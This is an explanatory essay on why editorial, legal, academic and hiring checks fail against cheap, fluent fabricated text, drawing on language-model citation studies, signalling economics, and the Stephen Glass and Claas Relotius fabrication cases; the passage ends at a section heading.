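# How institutional verification fails against fluent machine-fabricated text

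## What institutions check when a text arrives, and what they take on trust

Institutional verification is how an organisation decides whether it can rely on a text from outside. Magazines verify story proposals, courts verify lawyers' written arguments, journals verify manuscripts, employers verify job applications, and public agencies verify letters about planned rules. The person or office that decides is the gatekeeper. Fabrication is invented content that an author presents as fact, such as people, quotations, data, court cases, or references to books and articles, whether the author or a machine invented it. Forgers did this long before computers could help, but since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to request fluent invented text from a large language model (a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of it). Such text has got past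 editors, lawyers and peer reviewers.

### A pitch from a stranger

In late September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, invited freelance writers to propose stories about the privatisation of health care. One pitch, from a writer using the name Victoria Goldiee, had a catchy angle, the rise of "membership medicine". The writer seemed to have done much of the reporting already, and the email included quotes from a consultant in Vancouver, a construction worker in Hamilton and Danielle Martin, a Toronto physician.

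Hune-Brown searched for the writer's name and found pieces in well-known magazines and newspapers. The editors discussed the pitch at their story meeting and decided to assign it. They had examined an email and earlier articles, and had assumed that the sender wrote the email, that the articles were honest work and that the interviews had taken place.

Hune-Brown then searched for the articles Goldiee claimed to have published in Canada and found none. The magazine contacted Martin, who had never heard of Goldiee. Ten minutes before a scheduled video call, Goldiee backed out of video and spoke by phone instead. Goldiee said a personal assistant had done the interview, and hung up a few questions later.

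### Six checks, and what a forger needs for each

Hune-Brown ended up using most of the six checks available to any gatekeeper. They are best compared by what a forger must supply to pass each one.

A *reading check* judges a text by its own plausibility, style and consistency, either by eye or with software. To pass, a forger needs only words that sound right to the particular reader, which is easy with quotations. A Scottish law journal had printed false quotations under the Goldiee byline, and its editor told Hune-Brown that they had raised no suspicion because they were what one would expect the people quoted to say. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, are also reading checks because they examine only the words.

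A *record check* looks up whether a cited work, case, person or place exists in an independent record, and whether that record matches what the text claims. To pass both parts, a forger must find a real item that supports the claim. Passing only the first part is much easier. *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment on lawyers who had put false citations before the courts, describes a barrister who relied on a housing case called *El Gendi*. The case does not exist, but its citation number belongs to a real dispute over a charity's business rates. A clerk who confirmed only that the number was valid would have accepted the citation. The record must also be independent of the submitter. A web search for a freelancer's byline does not meet this requirement, because it returns whatever the freelancer has already published.

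In a *contact check*, the gatekeeper contacts the person the text quotes or names, using an address found independently of the submitter. The independent address matters most. Poynter (2016) reported that Juan Thompson, a reporter at the news site The Intercept, had set up an email account to impersonate a source. Scientists have similarly deceived journals that let authors suggest their own reviewers. *Peer review for biomedical publications* describes a researcher in Taiwan who created 130 fraudulent email accounts for use in peer review, and a journal that retracted 60 papers as a result. If the gatekeeper finds the address independently, the forger needs an accomplice at that address or a source who cannot be reached.

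An *identity check* establishes that submitters are who they say they are, so a forger using a false name needs documents, or a face and a voice, to match it. Passing the check doesn't show that they have done, or will do, the work behind the text. Krichel (2026), in *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?*, describes how editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received three nearly identical pitches within three minutes. Krichel asked the sender for a video call and did not expect anyone to appear. A young man joined the call. He was a real person but had no plans to speak to any sources.

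An *evidence check* asks for the underlying material, such as recordings, notes, raw data or original documents. To pass it, a forger has to fabricate supporting material that agrees with the text. The Local now asks all its freelancers for annotated drafts, Hune-Brown told Krichel. How much an evidence check adds probably depends on the kind of material. A language model can also write typed interview notes, but a recording of a named person or a data file straight from an instrument is harder to fake.

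In a *live check*, the submitter explains or redoes the work in conversation or under observation, so a forger has to know the material during the check itself. On the phone, Goldiee described the story in roughly the same words as the pitch, as if paraphrasing a document.

### Procedures for honest mistakes

Most institutions read a text, consult records when something looks odd, and seldom go further. They designed their procedures to catch honest mistakes, which tend to leave signs such as a total that does not add up, a misspelt name, or a date that disagrees with the reference books. Checking a text for consistency and against standard works catches many of these mistakes. But institutions take the submitter's word for what only the submitter saw, such as an interview, an experiment, or a client's papers, so a fabricator can get the checkable parts right and invent the rest.

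Gatekeepers readily admit that they rely on trust. According to the High Court of Justice, justice in English courts depends on judges being able to rely "without question on the integrity" of those who appear before them. The editors of *PLoS Medicine*, in *A New Year's Wish List for Authors, Reviewers, Readers—and Ourselves* (2009), wrote that research publishing is "predicated, above all, on trust". *Scientific slop*, an October 2026 paper on AI and genomics, points out that funders leave it to researchers to demonstrate integrity, although researchers know far more than funders about what they actually did. In 2006, a study in *The Lancet* on painkillers and oral cancer turned out to be made up. The journal's editor, Richard Horton, responded that peer review was good at finding poorly designed studies but "not designed to pick up fabricated research" (quoted in Gallagher's *Fraud*).

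Not everyone accepts that defence. Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, trace the idea that reviewers should keep fraud out of the record to the late 1980s, when scandals in American science brought the threat of intervention by Congress. Leading scientists held up peer review as proof that science policed itself. One director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, testified that misconduct was not a problem and never would be. At a publishers' meeting in 1989, a librarian concluded, with much support from the others, that journals ought to guarantee their products free of fraud at such subscription prices. Those who insist that peer review was never designed for this purpose are mostly editors and publishers, who would have to pay for the alternative. Horbach and Halffman also note that journals can catch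 some kinds of misconduct with added tools, such as software that compares images or finds copied text, though a single reviewer can hardly be expected to spot carefully fabricated data.

A better argument for leaving checks as they are is that outright fabrication is rare. Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute at Oxford made this point about the dozens of fact-checkers at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, in a report carried by Bangor Daily News. He said that their work is not designed to catch deliberate fabrication, and that redirecting all their efforts towards it would make little sense. If one article in many thousands is invented, nearly all the second calls to sources would find nothing. But this argument holds only while the base rate, the share of all submissions that are fabricated, stays low. Hune-Brown's previous open call had produced the usual mixture of usable and unusable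 ideas, "all recognizably human". His 2025 call, more than a year later, brought in Goldiee and a flood of pitches, many of which looked machine-made on a second reading.

### Why language models invent references

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training, the developer adjusts the model until, for any stretch of text, it gives high probability to the tokens that usually come next. To write, it picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. It looks nothing up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool.

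Language models reproduce grammar and tone extremely well because both follow patterns that recur everywhere. The form of a bibliographic reference (surnames, year, a title with the right technical words, a journal, a volume number) is as regular as grammar, but its content is close to arbitrary, because no general pattern reveals who wrote a little-read article in 2010. A model can therefore produce a perfect-looking reference without having retained any actual one. A *hallucinated reference* is a citation produced by a language model to a work or court case that does not exist, whether or not the author who pastes it in knows this.

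Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the point mathematically. Take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a valid set *V* and an erroneous set *E*. Make a test that is half true statements and half random false ones, and sort it by the model's own probabilities, counting a statement as valid when its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|. If err_iiv is the share that this procedure sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the rate at which the model generates false statements satisfies

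err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is and is normally small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show what the bound means. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. For someone whose birthday never appeared in the training text, the sorting is no better than a coin toss, err_iiv is near one half, and the bound on false answers approaches 1. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text: if a fifth of the birthdays there appear exactly once, one should expect the model, before further training, to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

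Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models undermines this effort. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two other explanations: a proof that no computable model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and the observation that training on human approval favours answers people like to hear. Neither excludes the statistical account, which fits references particularly well because it predicts which ones will be wrong.

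In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for 100 computer-science references and checked each by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the record almost word for word. In response to a question about marketing, the model invented a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". It took some of the authors' names from one genuine study and the opening of the title from another, and placed the article in a real journal. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that a 2023 test of two earlier ChatGPT models had already found real authors' names attached to fictitious titles. Looking only for familiar names would not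 catch such references.

Newer models invent references less often, but they still do it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and had models released between March 2023 and May 2026 supply it, again without web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but in about half its responses it gave no reference and stated that it could not supply a reliable one. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. The study did not test models that search a database as they write, which may well do better.

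When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time, usually because invented names followed a correct first author. Other responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as an immunotherapy article with the identifier of an economics paper. This is the *El Gendi* problem again, and a check that only confirms that the identifier resolves will miss it. A blacklist of known fakes wouldn't help much either. Fifty of the passages had contained a false reference when they were first published, but models given the same passages hardly ever reproduced it and made up new ones instead.

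### Fraud, carelessness and imposture

A false quotation looks the same on the page whether its author meant to deceive or failed to check. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article because it contained quotations that a software engineer had never said. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives reporter Benj Edwards's account that he was working in bed with a fever, pasted the engineer's blog post into ChatGPT, and printed the resulting paraphrase as the engineer's own words without checking the original. The European newspaper group Mediahuis suspended a senior figure, Peter Vandermeersch, over similar false quotations. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of his 53 newsletter posts contained quotations that AI or someone else had made up.

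Careless authors and deliberate fraudsters call for different checks. Edwards had a genuine source, a public blog post, and anyone who compared the article with it would have found the error in minutes. Careless authors will usually hand over their sources because they believe the sources support them. A fraudster will supply false material, as Thompson did with the email account, so the gatekeeper has to check the text independently of the submitter.

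*Data we can trust*, by the editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, reports that when they find the same image used for two different samples, they frequently cannot determine whether it "is fraud or simple carelessness". The distinction matters a great deal for punishment. In English law, as the High Court of Justice explains, a lawyer who puts false material before a court is in contempt only if they know it is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. Negligence is not enough, though it will probably still lead to a referral to the lawyer's regulator. Intent makes no difference to the decision whether to accept the text, because a case that does not exist cannot support an argument.

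In imposture, the sender's identity is false, though every statement in the text may be correct. The trade publication Press Gazette has listed 50 quoted "experts" and linked brands that publishers should treat with caution, and has compiled more than 500 stories in major news outlets that drew on one company's press releases containing fake and misleading comment. Advice about damp walls could be sound and still come from a surveyor who does not exist. Only a check on the surveyor would reveal this, because a record check on the advice would find nothing wrong.

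Sometimes an institution needs to know who sent a text. Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and dropped the plan. Government Technology reported a later finding that an AI-powered advocacy platform had generated the comments. A regulator can judge the arguments in a letter regardless of who drafted it, but it also counts letters, and the wording cannot show whether a resident chose to send one.

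### Machine-written and fabricated

Institutions cannot simplify the problem by asking whether a machine wrote the text, because most biomedical papers now appear to have had some machine help. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025 had some help from a language model. They took words that language models overuse, projected how often authors would have used them had the habits of 2018 to 2022 continued, and combined the excess across many such words. "These", for instance, was projected to appear in about 33% of abstracts that month but appeared in 50%. The method measures a whole body of papers and cannot show whether a particular paper had such help. It also assumes that people's own vocabulary has not drifted much since 2022, which the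 researchers acknowledge grows less certain each year.

Even with a generous allowance for error, machine assistance is now normal in that literature, but there is no sign that fabrication is. An earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues of about 2.5 million biomedical papers flagged thousands of suspected false references. Most of the assisted authors were presumably polishing or translating accounts of work they had done. People also fabricate without AI. Thompson's interview with a mass murderer's non-existent cousin predates ChatGPT, and the High Court of Justice recalls a barrister who was jailed for 12 months for having a fake authority placed before a court.

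An institution that treats signs of machine writing as signs of fabrication will wrongly suspect authors from some countries more often than others. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that language models helped write 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from everywhere else. The figure was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom, so a journal making this mistake would suspect Korean authors about three times as often as British ones.

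## Why cheap, tailored text weakens a check: costs and signals

Victoria Goldiee's pitch stood out at The Local because she appeared to have already interviewed several sources, which few people do for an uncommissioned story unless they are serious about it. The pitch also suited Hune-Brown, who had asked for stories where "health and money collide". He later suspected that a language model had reworked his request and flattered him with it. *Tailoring* means shaping a text to the known tastes and requirements of one gatekeeper.

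Tailored text used to be evidence about its author because it took time to write. Economic theory about when such an act carries information shows fairly precisely what language models change.

### When a costly act is informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by visible characteristics, such as education. Spence called these characteristics *signals* if applicants can change them at some cost, whether in money, time or mental strain. A signal separates good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice about acquiring it, and the employer learns nothing from it.

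Spence's example has two groups that the employer cannot tell apart. Members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a member of Group I *y* and a member of Group II only *y*/2, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Group I will not study if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and Group II will study if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** lies between 1 and 2. At *y\** = 1.5, a member of Group I would end up with 0.5 by studying and a member of Group II with 1.25, while either would end up with 1 by not studying. Only Group II therefore studies, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is correct.

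If the cost of education falls tenfold for both groups, the employer can restore the separation by requiring ten times as much education. If it falls to the same level *c* for both, no requirement *y\** can separate them, because Group I skips the education only if *cy\** is more than 1, and Group II gets it only if *cy\** is less than 1. Asking for longer cover letters or more detailed pitches fails for the same reason, since a language model supplies the extra detail to everyone at nearly the same cost.

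A magazine pitch was always a weaker signal than education is in Spence's model. Inventing three interviews has always been quicker than conducting them, so a well-researched pitch did not prove that its author was honest. But a forger still had to learn who the local experts were, write remarks they might plausibly make and tailor the pitch to one magazine, which kept out anyone unwilling to spend an afternoon on an attempt that might fail.

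Gatekeepers may also be slow to notice that a signal has stopped working. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive their recruits are and revise their beliefs, but an editor who prints an invented quotation learns of the mistake only if somebody exposes it. The people quoted may not object. One expert quoted in Goldiee's article for the design magazine Dwell told The Local that the words sounded exactly like something she would say, and that she was fine with them being out there.

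### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The main test of this theory on real decisions is *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which uses data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The paper covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. A language model graded the proposals on nine questions. Five, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the advert and understood the task. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and evidence of experience. A near-copy of another proposal by the same freelancer scored zero for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

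Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for a good proposal. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with the same increase in a proposal's chance of success as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. When the researchers split the score into tailoring and general quality, only tailoring had a detectable value to employers. Freelancers who spent longer between opening the advert and applying wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. More than three-quarters of the applications that the researchers could time took under two minutes, but employers could still learn something useful from that small effort.

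By the spring and summer of 2024, the same step up in score was worth only $15. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, against 5.2 for proposals sent before ChatGPT, and those written with the tool in less time tended to score higher. A high score no longer predicted that the job would be finished well. The time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted this, but employers cannot see how long an application took.

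Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers in this market tend to charge more, so they lose work when employers know little besides price. Average wages fell by 5%, and employers broke almost exactly even, since they paid less for weaker work. The simulation assumes a complete loss of information, but the observed value of a good proposal had dropped by only about two-fifths, so the actual shift in who got hired was presumably smaller, at least by mid-2024.

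*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the April 2023 launch of the AI tool on the same site. Only subscribers on certain plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had. After the launch, the link between tailoring, measured by shared keywords, and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who did their own tailoring lost much of the benefit too. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which reflects past work and so favours established freelancers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the five months they observed. This does not support the simulated fall in wages, but it does not rule out that employers were choosing less able people.

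Machine help with writing can also improve a gatekeeper's judgement. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. In their mathematical model, pitches become more alike and harder to rank if weaker candidates gain more from the help, but the differences widen if experts gain much more. On average, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9% and their demand for costlier information, such as background investigations, by 6 to 9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Presumably experts with imperfect English had found it harder to show what they knew, and ChatGPT removed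 that handicap.

Fabrication has no such benefit, because language models mainly help the people the gatekeeper wants to keep out. A reporter with real interviews needs little help describing them, but a forger with none can get every quotation from a model.

Better text does not always change the gatekeeper's decision, though. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some of 137 Dutch university students could use ChatGPT to write a cover letter to a multinational company. Recruiters who did not know which letters were written with ChatGPT's help graded those letters higher, and the weaker applicants gained most. But the assisted letters did not lead to more interviews, because recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's own motivation, and ChatGPT improved neither. The students had a free model that was already dated in the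 spring of 2024, so current models may well do better on motivation.

### Applicants who do not exist

The applicants in the freelance studies were mostly real people with polished letters, but employers also receive applications with invented careers. Andrew Losowsky, who runs product development at the American news sites The Markup and CalMatters, advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, he describes answers to "Why do you want to work with us?" that followed a nearly identical four-sentence pattern, drawing in turn on the organisation's "About" page and the job advert. Several résumés listed work that fitted the advert almost perfectly but made no sense for the stated employer. One applicant from a trucking company claimed to have often built data dashboards with journalists, and another applicant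 claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

One suspicious candidate listed a company where Losowsky knew someone. The acquaintance confirmed that the man had worked there and recommended him highly, so the candidate passed the contact check. In the video interview, he said it was freezing that day in his home town in North Carolina, where the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. Losowsky sent a screenshot to the acquaintance, who replied that this was not the person the company had hired. The impostor had used a real person's record, so checking the record alone could not expose him.

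Such applications are worth sending even if very few succeed, and they make every other application harder to judge.

### The arithmetic of a flood

Let *f* be the base rate of fabrication. Let *q* be the share of fabricated submissions that pass the gatekeeper's check and *h* the share of honest ones that pass. The share of *accepted* texts that are fabricated is then

*f·q* / (*f·q* + (1 − *f*)·*h*).

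These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. An editor receives 1,000 pitches, of which 2% are fabricated, and accepts 30% of the fabricated ones and half of the honest ones. The editor accepts 6 fabrications and 490 honest pitches, so about 1% of the accepted work is false. If the base rate rises to 30% and the fabrications read as well as the honest pitches, half of each pass. The editor then accepts 150 fabrications and 350 honest pitches, so 30% of the accepted work is false, the same share as in the pitches received. Whenever *q* equals *h*, the editor learns nothing about fabrication from the check, although it may still pick out the better stories.

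Most of this damage comes from the volume. If the fabrications had become more convincing but stayed at 2% of pitches, only 2% of the accepted work would be false. If they had grown to 30% of pitches without becoming more convincing, about 20% of it would be. To get back to the original 1% when 30% of pitches are fabricated, while still accepting half of the honest ones, the editor would need a check that lets through only one fabrication in 70.

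The base rate of forgery depends on whether forgery is profitable. An attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the payment. Outrider, a non-profit publication that carried a Goldiee article, states on its website that it pays $1,000 per article. If a forger hypothetically values a day's writing at $200, a pitch that takes a day is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of success. If a model writes the pitch for a dollar of computing, the chance need only exceed 0.1%. A forger who sends 100 such pitches and sells one article has spent about $100 to earn $1,000. Producing the article adds little to the cost, and the forger loses nothing by abandoning a false name when an editor becomes suspicious.

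Forgers could once either send one crude letter to hundreds of gatekeepers, most of whom would discard it at a glance, or carefully tailor a few letters. With a model, they can tailor hundreds, so *f* and *q* rise together.

A dollar per text is plausible. A reporter at the technology news site 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 to set up a fully automated news site, which published 53 articles in a single day. At that pace, the set-up price would come to about 23 cents per article over 30 days. The articles were accurate as far as the reporter could tell, because the site copied other outlets' work without credit. The experiment shows the price of publishable text, and invented text doesn't need an original to copy.

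The time gatekeepers need for checks has not fallen in the same way. Suppose a contact check takes 20 minutes. Checking all of 200 pitches would take an editor about 67 hours. Checking only the pitches the editor is about to accept takes much less time. If 30% of the chosen pitches are fabricated, the editor has to check about seven to fill five places, which takes less than two and a half hours. If 90% are fabricated, the editor has to check about 50, which takes nearly 17 hours. Late checks can therefore remain manageable when there are very many pitches, but not when nearly all the well-written ones are false.

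The flood also takes up reading time, which hurts honest writers. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT, but employers seriously considered only about 17, up from 12. At The Local, Hune-Brown had always tried to answer every thoughtful pitch. After spending many hours on Goldiee, he returned to his inbox and thought it probably held pitches from some promising young writers, but he could not bear to look for them. In the formula, *h* fell. Unless *q* falls at least as fast, the fabricated share of accepted work also rises.

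AI has also reduced the work some checks require. A program can look up every reference in a manuscript in seconds, and Topaz and colleagues could hardly have audited 2.5 million papers by hand. Automated lookup helps most against careless authors, because a forger can use the same program to replace invented references with real ones. The gatekeeper then has to establish whether each source supports the claim, which takes longer. AI has helped least with contact checks, since an editor can automate the letter but must still wait for a person to answer.

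### Was supply ever the limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) doubt that cheaper falsehood changes much, arguing in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already abundant and almost free, yet the average internet user sees very few. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seeks out most of the rest. People's attention is finite, so a larger supply mostly goes unread. Reaching an audience costs more than writing for it, and generative AI does little to lower the cost of reaching one.

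Evidence from elections mostly supports this. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concluded that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections had not happened. It also noted that mass persuasion is hard by any means. In one experiment, about 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined the uses of AI in the 2024 elections that Wired had recorded. Half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

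Much of this argument fails when the reader is a gatekeeper. Members of the public can ignore a false story, and their limited attention protects them because most falsehoods never get any. But an editor who puts out an open call has promised to look at what strangers send, and anyone can send an email. Limited attention then makes the editor more vulnerable, because each extra submission takes time from the others. A forger also does not have to change anyone's mind. The gatekeeper has already used an advert or a call for pitches to describe what would be welcome, and one acceptance is enough to put a fabrication under a respected name.

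Evidence from Freelancer.com also weakens the objection that fabrication already took little effort. Most applicants there spent less than two minutes writing a proposal, but once they no longer had to, employers lost much of the information they had been getting from proposals.

Simon and colleagues credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals for the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies, so their reassurance about the public depends on these gatekeepers continuing to do their work. In 2023 they expected publishers' rules on AI to curb accidental errors in the news, but allowed that publishers might fail to adopt or enforce them. The invented quotations at Ars Technica show that such errors still get through, though not how often.

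Gatekeepers can limit suspect applications by choosing where they advertise. When Losowsky took the job advert down from three large job boards after less than a day and relied on his organisation's own outreach instead, suspect applications slowed to a trickle. The supply of machine-written résumés had not changed, but fewer forgers knew where to send them. A cap or a fee on submissions similarly makes forgery less worthwhile.

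The objection also holds for frauds with a large reward. A scientist willing to spend a month inventing a clinical trial to advance a career already had time to write it up, so generating the text quickly changes little. It matters far more for a fabrication that brings in a few hundred dollars, which used to be hardly worth an afternoon's work.

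## Fabricators before language models, and how they were caught

The best-known fabricators before ChatGPT spent a great deal of time fabricating by hand. Most worked under their own names for institutions that knew them, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. In the five cases below, inquiries and the people who exposed the fraud recorded in detail what the fabricator invented, which checks the fabrications passed and how they were discovered.

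### Stephen Glass

Stephen Glass wrote for The New Republic, a political magazine in Washington. Between June 1996 and May 1998 he invented material for more than 40 articles there and elsewhere, according to *In re Glass* (2014), the Supreme Court of California ruling that refused him a licence to practise law. "Hack Heaven", the article that ended his career in journalism, was about Ian Restil, a 15-year-old who broke into the systems of a software firm called Jukt Micronics and posted every employee's salary on its website. Glass invented both the boy and the firm. Salon (1998) also identified the article's "Center for Interstate Online Investigations" and "Uniform Computer Security Act" as inventions.

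The New Republic's fact-checkers relied on the reporter's notes for scenes that only the reporter had witnessed, and Stephen Glass wrote false notes. He also made a website, business cards and voicemails, and once had his brother pose as a source to convince his editor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court weighs granting disgraced journalist Stephen Glass law license* (2013). Checks of evidence and contacts failed because Glass supplied both. When people he had written about complained, the magazine at first took his side.

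Adam Penenberg, who covered technology for the Forbes website, at first assumed that Glass had beaten him to a good story. But he had never heard of anything in it. He told the *American Journalism Review* that he emailed hackers he knew and trusted, and none of them had heard of it either. Then he searched the web for Jukt Micronics. Penenberg (1998), in *lies, damned lies, and fiction*, remarked that it is hard to prove something does not exist. But a large software firm should leave traces, so each search that found none made it less likely that the firm existed.

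When Forbes took its questions to The New Republic, the editor, Charles Lane, had Glass take him to the Maryland building where the article had placed a hackers' conference. Lane learned that the building had been closed on the day of the supposed conference, and soon fired Glass. Salon thought the invented names would have made any knowledgeable technology reporter suspicious, but The New Republic was a political weekly, and no technology reporter had read the article before it went to print.

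### Claas Relotius

Der Spiegel, Germany's leading news magazine, checked far more than The New Republic did. Claas Relotius began freelancing for it in 2014 and joined the staff in 2017. He wrote or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, and won some 40 prizes. He specialised in *Reportage*, long narrative journalism told in scenes. One of his most decorated articles was about two Syrian orphans in Turkey, a boy called Ahmed and his sister. Ahmed had supposedly buried his mother by hand. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) reports that the mother was alive and working in a furniture store, and that the girl, if she existed, was not Ahmed's sister. Relotius also spent 38 days in Fergus Falls, a small Minnesota town, then filled his portrait of it with people he had made up or given false jobs and illnesses.

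The magazine's checking department, called Dokumentation, had about 60 full-time staff by CJR's count. The magazine later put the number at around 80, about 50 of whom checked texts. They worked in specialist groups that matched the magazine's desks, and many had doctorates in their fields. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team* reports that they often supplied research while a reporter was still writing, and then checked the manuscript. Their database had grown since the first issue in 1947 and took in 60,000 articles and official documents a week. University of Hamburg researchers once counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue.

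The checkers compared articles against records on a scale that few publications could match, but a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that they did not contact the subjects of articles. They would have caught an error in a minister's age but could miss an invented conversation with a militiaman.

After the scandal, Der Spiegel set up a commission of two of its own editors and the outside journalist Brigitte Fehrle. Its report, *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), shows that the check on Relotius was weaker than the size of the fact-checking department suggests. A single checker, with one half-time colleague, handled everything from the section that published Relotius, wherever in the world a story took place, and seldom asked the specialists for help. Other checkers had noticed that the manuscripts this checker handled came back with almost no corrections. The department's rules also required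 less checking of descriptions of places and social settings in Reportage than in news. When the magazine re-examined the articles, it found many plain factual errors that the ordinary procedure should have caught, and enough of them together might have raised doubts about Relotius.

Relotius refused to speak to the commission, so its account of his methods comes from colleagues and documents. He pointed the checkers towards trivial problems and told them not to bother with other passages, saying he had the information from the local police. He told editors that he had forgotten or mislaid notes and recordings, and they believed him. According to CJR, he set up false email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources so that he could show them to editors and checkers. If a checker had written to one of those addresses, Relotius could have replied as the source.

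He also kept his work away from people who could have contradicted it. The commission documented attempts to influence the online publication or English translation of six articles, including those about Fergus Falls and the Syrian children. He objected to printing critical letters from readers and avoided recording an interview about how he had reported one story.

Even so, some people did point out errors. In November 2015 a reader wrote to the editor's office about an article on a British woman who had used an old shell as a vase. He had found errors in it with a simple Google search. The decisive one was the claim that the shell was still live, which Relotius had apparently taken from British newspapers without checking. The office forwarded the email to the editor-in-chief and the head of the section, and nobody replied. In 2017 colleagues at the company's television arm went to Iraq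 to film a boy from another article. They found him in a different prison, under a different name, and learned that the other main character, whom Relotius had described as the boy's brother, probably wasn't. Relotius came to the editing room and explained the discrepancies away. The film-makers did not pursue the matter, partly because they assumed that Dokumentation had checked the article.

Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter who shared a byline with Relotius on "Jaeger's Border" in November 2018, had more at stake. Moreno had reported on migrants crossing Mexico, and Relotius described an armed militia waiting for them on the American side. Moreno knew of a photographer who had worked in the area for 20 years without getting inside such a group, yet Relotius had managed it almost at once. Then he saw the pictures chosen for the article. The man Relotius called Jaeger had appeared in The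 New York Times as Chris Maloof. Moreno warned the checker, who answered that he was responsible only for ordinary verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

On 16 November Moreno told the head of the section, Matthias Geyer, that parts of the story were false, and two days later he sent the evidence. The commission thought his email was clear enough, and that a message to Maloof or a call to the photographer could have settled the matter. Instead, the editors passed the email to Relotius and asked for a written reply. On 30 November Moreno, at his own expense, drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona to see Tim Foley, another man in the story, and showed him a photograph of Relotius. Neither Foley nor Maloof knew him, and Maloof held up his hands to the camera to show that they lacked the tattoos described in the article. On the day Moreno met Foley, the magazine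 published a cover story with passages by Relotius set in Kiribati, a Pacific island state he had never visited.

When editors showed Relotius the videos, he produced an email from Foley's wife that seemed to confirm that he had met Foley. He had altered the original, an angry message asking how he could write about the militia without having been there. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's top editors, thought the forged version was strong enough to cast doubt on the videos. Relotius had also shown an email from a supposed militiaman, so Moreno had a friend open an account with an address one digit different and send the magazine an absurd message confirming everything Relotius said, which showed how little such an email proved. On 13 December staff opened Relotius's work account and found the original email from Foley's wife. He confessed that afternoon.

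### What Der Spiegel changed
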